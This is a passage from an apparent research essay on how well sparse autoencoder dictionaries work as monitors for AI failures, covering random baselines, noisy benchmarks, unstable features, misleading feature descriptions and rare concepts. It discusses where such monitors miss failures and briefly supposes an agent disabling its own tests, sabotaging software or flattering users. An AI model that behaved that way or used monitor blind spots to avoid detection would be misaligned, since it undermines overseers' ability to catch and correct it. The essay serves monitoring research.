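Automatic descriptions of the features also barely distinguished the trained dictionary from the one with near-random directions. In another version of the test, the descriptions predicted a feature's activity with 0.90 accuracy for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the other.

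These comparisons are weaker evidence against dictionaries than they first appear. "Close to random" allows a cosine similarity as low as 0.8 to the starting direction, which leaves room for a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such a feature could have learned a great deal. Fixing the directions at random also leaves the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, free to learn. The most relevant comparison for a monitor is the last row, where the encoder is random. Single features there were 14 points better than guessing, compared with 22 for the trained dictionary. Training clearly helped, but tens of thousands of random detectors will include some that happen to work for common topics.

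Korznikov and colleagues say their work criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs, not the method itself. Other tests support that criticism. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The features were about as easy to describe as those from trained models. The later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports the same for many settings across a range of model sizes. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even an untrained SAE matched more human-labelled concepts as its dictionary grew. That paper therefore subtracts the untrained SAE's score before comparing dictionaries.

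Some benchmarks are also too noisy to settle the question. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests, by repeating each test with different random seeds. On the single-feature test that Korznikov's team used, a single run can reliably distinguish two dictionaries only if their scores differ by at least 0.035. The gap between the trained dictionary and the one with fixed random directions was 0.029. The team averaged over three training runs, which makes smaller gaps detectable, but a gap this size is still weak evidence either way. A version of the test built on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues can detect a difference of 0.004 and was the most reliable score in the audit. Two other scores, which measure how well removing features changes a classifier, sometimes got worse as the SAE trained for longer.

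General benchmarks mostly test common concepts, which both good and bad dictionaries tend to cover. Their scores therefore deserve little weight when choosing a dictionary to look for unforeseen failures.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Retraining an SAE from a different random start changes many of its features. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that only 30% of features recurred between two runs on Llama-3-8B, a smaller overlap than in Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries. A feature that would have revealed a failure might therefore be in one dictionary and missing from the next.

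The features that most affect a model's predictions can be the least stable across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 were missing from a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction described earlier from many different sets of features, and different runs learn different sets. Removing that direction before training raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Adding a small penalty on total strength to a TopK SAE raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2. However, removing the direction did not make the dictionary as a whole much more stable.

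More training data makes features more stable, though it doesn't fix absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. Under a strict matching criterion, the share of features that matched rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that features are stable. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction. This suggests that instability loses little information about common concepts, but rare concepts also contribute little to reconstruction, so their features could be among the unstable ones.

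An operator could train several SAEs and search all of them. If each had an independent 50% chance of containing the feature, at least one of four would contain it about 94% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a concept too rare for one dictionary is probably too rare for the others. Each extra dictionary also adds false alarms. A dense probe doesn't need this repeated training, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best solution for a given set of labels.

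### Features that people pass over

A reliable feature doesn't help if a misleading description leads an investigator to skip it. In AxBench, choosing features by description gave a much lower AUC than choosing them with labels. One reason descriptions mislead is that they rely on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

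Testing a feature's description on closely related examples can correct it. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so "typing errors" would have been the wrong description. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, and they concluded that it represented a wide range of errors in code. An investigator worried about sabotaged software would want to read that feature, but might well skip it if it were labelled "typing errors".

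Descriptions are also based on ordinary text, which may contain no examples of the failure. A feature that activates when an agent disables its own tests might activate most strongly on software testing manuals, and so get a harmless description. An investigator can reduce this risk by writing new descriptions from the conversations under investigation, at least for features whose activity has changed.

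Another difficulty is that some features seem to represent operations instead of topics. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and measured how the model's output scores changed. Features tied to facts, such as a city's country, often had related effects in different contexts, while the effects of features tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varied widely. A list of example texts may not reveal what an operation feature does. This could matter for failures like flattery, where the model repeats the user's opinion whatever the subject.

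### What better training can fix

The cut-off problem and much of the instability among important features come from particular designs, and modest changes to training have already reduced both. Poor recovery also looks fixable for reasonably common concepts, if developers have enough compute to search for the best strengths on every activation. Absorption is harder to fix because it lowers the loss that training minimises, so removing it requires a different objective.

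Rarity is the most fundamental limit. Any method that minimises average error with a fixed number of features will leave out concepts so rare that they barely affect that average. Developers can change the training text or give rare examples more weight, but both require some idea of what to look for.

A dense probe isn't limited by the size of a dictionary. Three labelled examples can define a direction for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, provided the language model represents it. If the model doesn't, neither method can detect it. Somebody also has to name the failure before the probe can be trained, and the probe can still miss kinds of failure that are absent from its few examples.

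Before relying on a dictionary, an operator can test what it misses by repeating Anthropic's frequency test on the service's own traffic, using a few hundred harmless concepts that range from common to very rare. For each concept, the operator checks whether a feature exists, whether it still activates when the text is paraphrased, and whether someone who hasn't been told the concept could identify it from the feature's description. The frequency below which most concepts fail these checks roughly indicates how rare a failure can be before the dictionary is likely to miss it.
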